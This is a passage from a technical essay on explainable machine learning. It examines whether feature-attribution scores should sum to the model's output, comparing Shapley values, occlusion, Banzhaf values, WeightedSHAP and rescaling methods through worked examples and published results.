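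They describe two families of efficient allocations. One averages what each feature adds over random orders, which need not be equally likely. The other divides each joint effect among the features that produce it, in any proportions. In the running example, $f = x_1x_2 + 2x_3$, both families give $(\lambda, 1-\lambda, 2, 0)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Occlusion after multiplicative rescaling gives (0.75, 0.75, 1.5, 0), which belongs to neither family. It has the right sum but moves 0.5 of the effect of $x_3$ to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The argument for efficient allocations therefore doesn't automatically cover rescaled scores.

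Il Idrissi and colleagues show how much the value function matters with the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, whose two features are normally distributed and correlated. A common value function averages the model's output over the values that the missing features could take, given the known ones. An alternative, based on what are called oblique projections, separates the features' effects despite the correlation. For the input (2, 1) and a correlation of 0.5, their formulas give these Shapley values:

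| Value function | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Oblique projection | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the second row, each feature's score is its own term plus half the product. The totals differ because the first value function subtracts the average output of 0.5. Rescaling the first row to sum to 5 gives (4.17, 0.83), which is still far from (3, 2).

Efficient methods, whose scores sum to the same total, can still disagree about features the model ignores. Il Idrissi and colleagues divide the variance of the output $X_1 + X_2$ among $X_1$, $X_2$ and a third feature, $X_3$, which the model ignores but which is correlated with $X_1$. If that correlation is 0.8, the Shapley shares are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16. Another efficient method, proportional marginal effects, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

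### Efficiency and robustness

A second argument for efficiency is that it limits how unstable the scores can be. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, list the model's outputs for all $2^n$ coalitions in a vector $v$. Occlusion, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value each multiply this vector by a fixed matrix $A$. The spectral norm of $A$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can amplify a change in the outputs, so a smaller norm means more robust scores.

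Scores that are always zero would be perfectly robust, so Lin and colleagues require each score to lie between the smallest and largest amounts the feature adds to any coalition. Among rules that meet this requirement and treat interchangeable features alike, the norm ranges from $1/2^{n/2-1}$ for the Banzhaf value to $\sqrt{n+1}$ for occlusion. Among those that are also efficient, it ranges from $\sqrt{2/n}$ for the Shapley value to just under 2. Efficiency therefore guarantees a minimum level of robustness but also limits the maximum.

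The limit on the best case follows from the required total. Suppose the output at the input rises by 1 and the output at the baseline falls by 1. The change in $v$ then has length $\sqrt 2$, and the sum of the $n$ scores has to change by 2. The vector of score changes therefore has length at least $2/\sqrt n$, which is $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the length of the change in $v$.

Additively rescaled scores can violate the condition that Lin and colleagues impose, because null features can get nonzero scores. But additive rescaling is linear, so its norm can be calculated directly. With 10 features, the norms are:

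| Scores | Raw | After additive rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Shapley | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 3.32 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the correction makes occlusion about three times more robust and the Banzhaf value about seven times less robust. Multiplicative rescaling cannot be written as a fixed matrix and has no such guarantee, because its factor can change sharply when the raw sum is near zero.

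The ranking also depends on how one measures the change in outputs. When Lin and colleagues limit only the largest change in any single output, they get the same bound of $2\sqrt n$ for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and occlusion. They describe their bounds as conservative, so real attributions may be much more stable.

### Ranking without a total

Users who only want a ranking may not need efficiency, the requirement that scores sum to the output. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, make this argument about training data, where each example gets a score for how much it improves a trained model. Doubling every score changes the total but not the order of the examples. Dropping the efficiency axiom lets them give more weight to small or large subsets of examples.

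They tested this on 15 datasets by flipping 10% of the training labels and using the scores to find the wrong ones. A version that favours small coalitions had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leaving out one example at a time. But the Shapley value did slightly better when they removed the lowest-scoring examples and retrained the model, so the best weighting depended on the task.

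The label test sorts the scores into two clusters and flags examples below the lower cluster's centre. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes this threshold in the same way, so the test flags the same examples.

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) apply the idea to features. For each prediction, they try 13 weightings of coalition sizes (their appendix lists only 12), including the Shapley weights. For each weighting, they rank the features by absolute score, reveal them one at a time, and add up the distances between the model's output and its expected output given the revealed features. WeightedSHAP uses the weighting with the lowest total.

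In a simulation, they trained a linear model on 10,000 examples with 100 equally correlated features, of which 20 affected the outcome. With a correlation of 0.6, the results on 100 new examples were:

| Scores | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |
| Occlusion with conditional averages | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley values | 1.65 | 6.16 |

Shapley values were the easiest to estimate accurately but gave the worst feature order on this test. The main experiments used boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets, after adding artificial correlated features that tripled the number of features. WeightedSHAP had lower recovery errors than Shapley values on all eight datasets. On the airfoil data, its top 10 features predicted the outcome with a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley order never reached. On the fraud data, its top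 14 features gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, and the Shapley order never reached that either.

The recovery results favour WeightedSHAP by design, because its weights are selected to minimise the error that the experiment reports. The candidate weights include the Shapley weights, so WeightedSHAP cannot do worse than Shapley values on that measure. The outcome predictions are a more independent check, but they test something slightly different. Once all 15 airfoil features are included, every feature order must give the same error. If the Shapley order never reached 0.53, 10 features predicted the outcome better than all 15. Part of WeightedSHAP's advantage may therefore come from leaving out the artificial features.

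The recovery test can also be a poor guide to importance when features cancel. One of Kwon and Zou's two-feature models is $1.5x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.6. At (1, −2) the output is −0.5 and the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so $x_2$ ranks first. Revealing only $x_1$ gives an expected output of 2.1, an error of 2.6, while revealing only $x_2$ gives −3.8, an error of 3.3. The test therefore counts the Shapley order as wrong. But with neither feature revealed, the expected output is 0, an error of only 0.5. Revealing either feature alone makes the prediction worse, so it isn't obvious that $x_1$ is more important.

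These experiments show that Shapley weights can rank features poorly for a particular task. They don't show that requiring scores to sum to the output difference makes the ranking worse, since rescaling WeightedSHAP's scores to meet that requirement would leave their recovery error unchanged. Choosing weights freely conflicts with the four axioms taken together, not with the sum requirement alone.

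### Importance that need not add up

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) object to the requirement itself, asking why importance should add up at all when features interact. They study importance across a whole population and prefer to measure it with LOCO, the increase in prediction error when a feature is left out of the regression. A LOCO score has a clear meaning without reference to any total, whereas they find it hard to say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

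The product $x_1x_2$ illustrates the objection. Each factor is indispensable, so it is reasonable to say that losing either one removes the whole product. Both statements are true, and there is no reason for the two losses to sum to the product. A user who wants a total can report the joint effect as a single item, such as 1 for the pair and 2 for $x_3$ in the running example. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly scores groups of features. It proves that scores for individual features can fail even on simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for grouped scores.

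A known total is still useful for catching mistakes. Verdinelli and Wasserman discuss $d$ identical features with variance 1. The first has no effect on the outcome, and each of the others has a coefficient of $\gamma$. They give the first feature's Shapley value as $\gamma^2d^2$. But the Shapley values must sum to the explained variance, $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$, and identical features must get equal shares. With 10 features and $\gamma = 1$, the total is 81 and each share is 8.1, but the published formula gives the first feature 100, which is more than the total.

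Gradients do not need to sum to any particular total. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature and was never meant to divide the output among the features. They conclude that a test is fair only if its goal is compatible with the method's. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, the gradient is (2, 1) and the contributions to the output of 5 are (2, 3). Rescaling the gradient to sum to 5 gives (3.33, 1.67), which matches neither the sensitivities nor the contributions.

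Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that efficiency, linearity and zero scores for null features, together with a continuity condition, force the scores of a smooth, nearly linear model to stay close to its gradient times the distance from the baseline. They call the efficiency and null-feature axioms overly restrictive and keep only linearity. But a method can then give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect. One method that follows from their framework scores a feature by the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly between 0 and 1. For the model $f = x_1$, it gives $x_2$ a score of 0.5.

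### Equal sums and equal values

In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues (averages of a player's contributions, weighted by coalition size) are identical if their scores add up to the same total in every game.

The proof can use the simple games from Shapley's theorem, which have a nonzero value only when all $k$ players in a set $T$ are present. A semivalue gives zero to players outside $T$ and the same score to each player inside it. The scores therefore sum to $k$ times that shared score, so the sum determines it. Linearity then determines the scores in every other game.

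The condition "in every game" is essential. For $x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, occlusion gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Both sum to the output difference of zero, but the occlusion scores are twice as large. The restriction to semivalues is also essential. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou restate the result for any two "attribution methods", which is too broad, because a rule that always gives the whole total to the first feature has the same sums as the Shapley value.

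The proposition means that if two different semivalues are rescaled to have equal sums in every game, at least one of them is no longer a semivalue. If one is the Shapley value, the other must lose linearity, symmetry or the null-feature property, as Banzhaf values do when they are normalized. A study that compares Shapley values with rescaled occlusion is therefore comparing them with a new method, and its result may not apply to occlusion without rescaling.

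### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that are linear and complete (the paper's term for efficient), such as integrated gradients and SHAP. It proves that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, inferring a model's behaviour from these methods' scores alone can be no better than random guessing.

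Two models with one feature each show how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls in a straight line to 1 at $x = 1$. The output difference is 1 in both models, so every efficient method gives the feature a score of 1. But if $x$ increases slightly from 1, the output rises in model A and falls in model B. Any rule that predicts the direction from the score gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

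The same problem arises in larger models. The difference between B and A is a bump that is zero at both the baseline and the input, and integrated gradients and Shapley values give it a score of zero. Because both methods are linear, adding the bump to any model changes how the model responds near the input but leaves all the scores unchanged.

The gradient does distinguish the two models, since it is 1 in A and −2 in B. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise show that the gradient can succeed at questions about local behaviour where complete and linear methods fail. Multiplicative rescaling would remove this advantage here, because it turns the gradient-times-input scores of 1 and −2 both into 1. With more features, rescaling keeps the ratios between the scores, so some of the local information survives.

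The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but they may still succeed on many actual models. Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result and experiments on eight datasets, so their argument doesn't rest only on the worst case. The theorem doesn't rule out reliable inferences when the user knows that the model is linear or simple, or has some other helpful structure. It also doesn't apply to users who can run the model again. In the example, one more run at $x = 1.1$ would settle the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then considering direct tests of this kind.

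Efficient scores are still valid as an account of the output difference, despite the theorem. Both models' outputs rise by 1 between baseline and input, and the feature is responsible for all of that increase. The error is to read the score as a prediction of what a small change would do.

### From the axiom to rescaling

Even if efficiency is desirable, satisfying it after rescaling is no evidence that a method is good. Multiplicative rescaling can make any scores sum to the output unless they sum to zero, and additive rescaling can do so for any scores, including random numbers. The next table shows both rescalings applied to four arbitrary numbers in the running example, where the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0).

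| Scores | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum | Squared distance to Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numbers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.50 |
| Multiplicative | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 3 | 5.63 |
| Additive | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 3 | 4.25 |

Both rescaled versions are efficient, yet they give the most important feature the lowest score and a large score to a feature that does nothing. With $n$ features, the required total determines only one score once the other $n-1$ are chosen, so for an image of 50,176 pixels, 50,175 scores could take any values.

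The sum before rescaling is more informative. Random scores would rarely add up to nearly the output difference, so a small gap between the sum and that difference is some evidence that the software computes the integral in integrated gradients correctly. Rescaling before measuring the gap removes this evidence.

Even methods that are efficient by design can give scores that mislead a user. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation can all give nonzero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, if one feature contains a signal plus noise and another contains only the noise, a model can subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. The model uses the second feature, although that feature can't predict the target on its own. LIME and plain gradients,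 which aren't efficient by design, also give such features nonzero scores, so efficiency neither causes nor prevents the problem.

Other tests don't always detect bad scores. Wang and Wang masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs in order of their scores and found that a VGG-16 network's performance fell faster with random scores than with Grad-CAM, but they don't conclude that random scores explain the network better.

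The case for rescaling is good when the scores estimate something known to be efficient. By the projection argument, additive rescaling then always reduces the squared error unless the gap is zero. FastSHAP is a clear case because its network estimates Shapley values, so any gap must be an error. The same holds for occlusion when it is used as a quick estimate of Shapley values, but not when it is used to measure the effect of removing each feature alone.

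The reply justifies the correction but doesn't show whether the method is good. In the table, additive rescaling brings even the arbitrary numbers closer to the Shapley values, reducing the squared distance from 4.5 to 4.25. Occlusion has a gap of the same size, so its squared distance also falls by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25.
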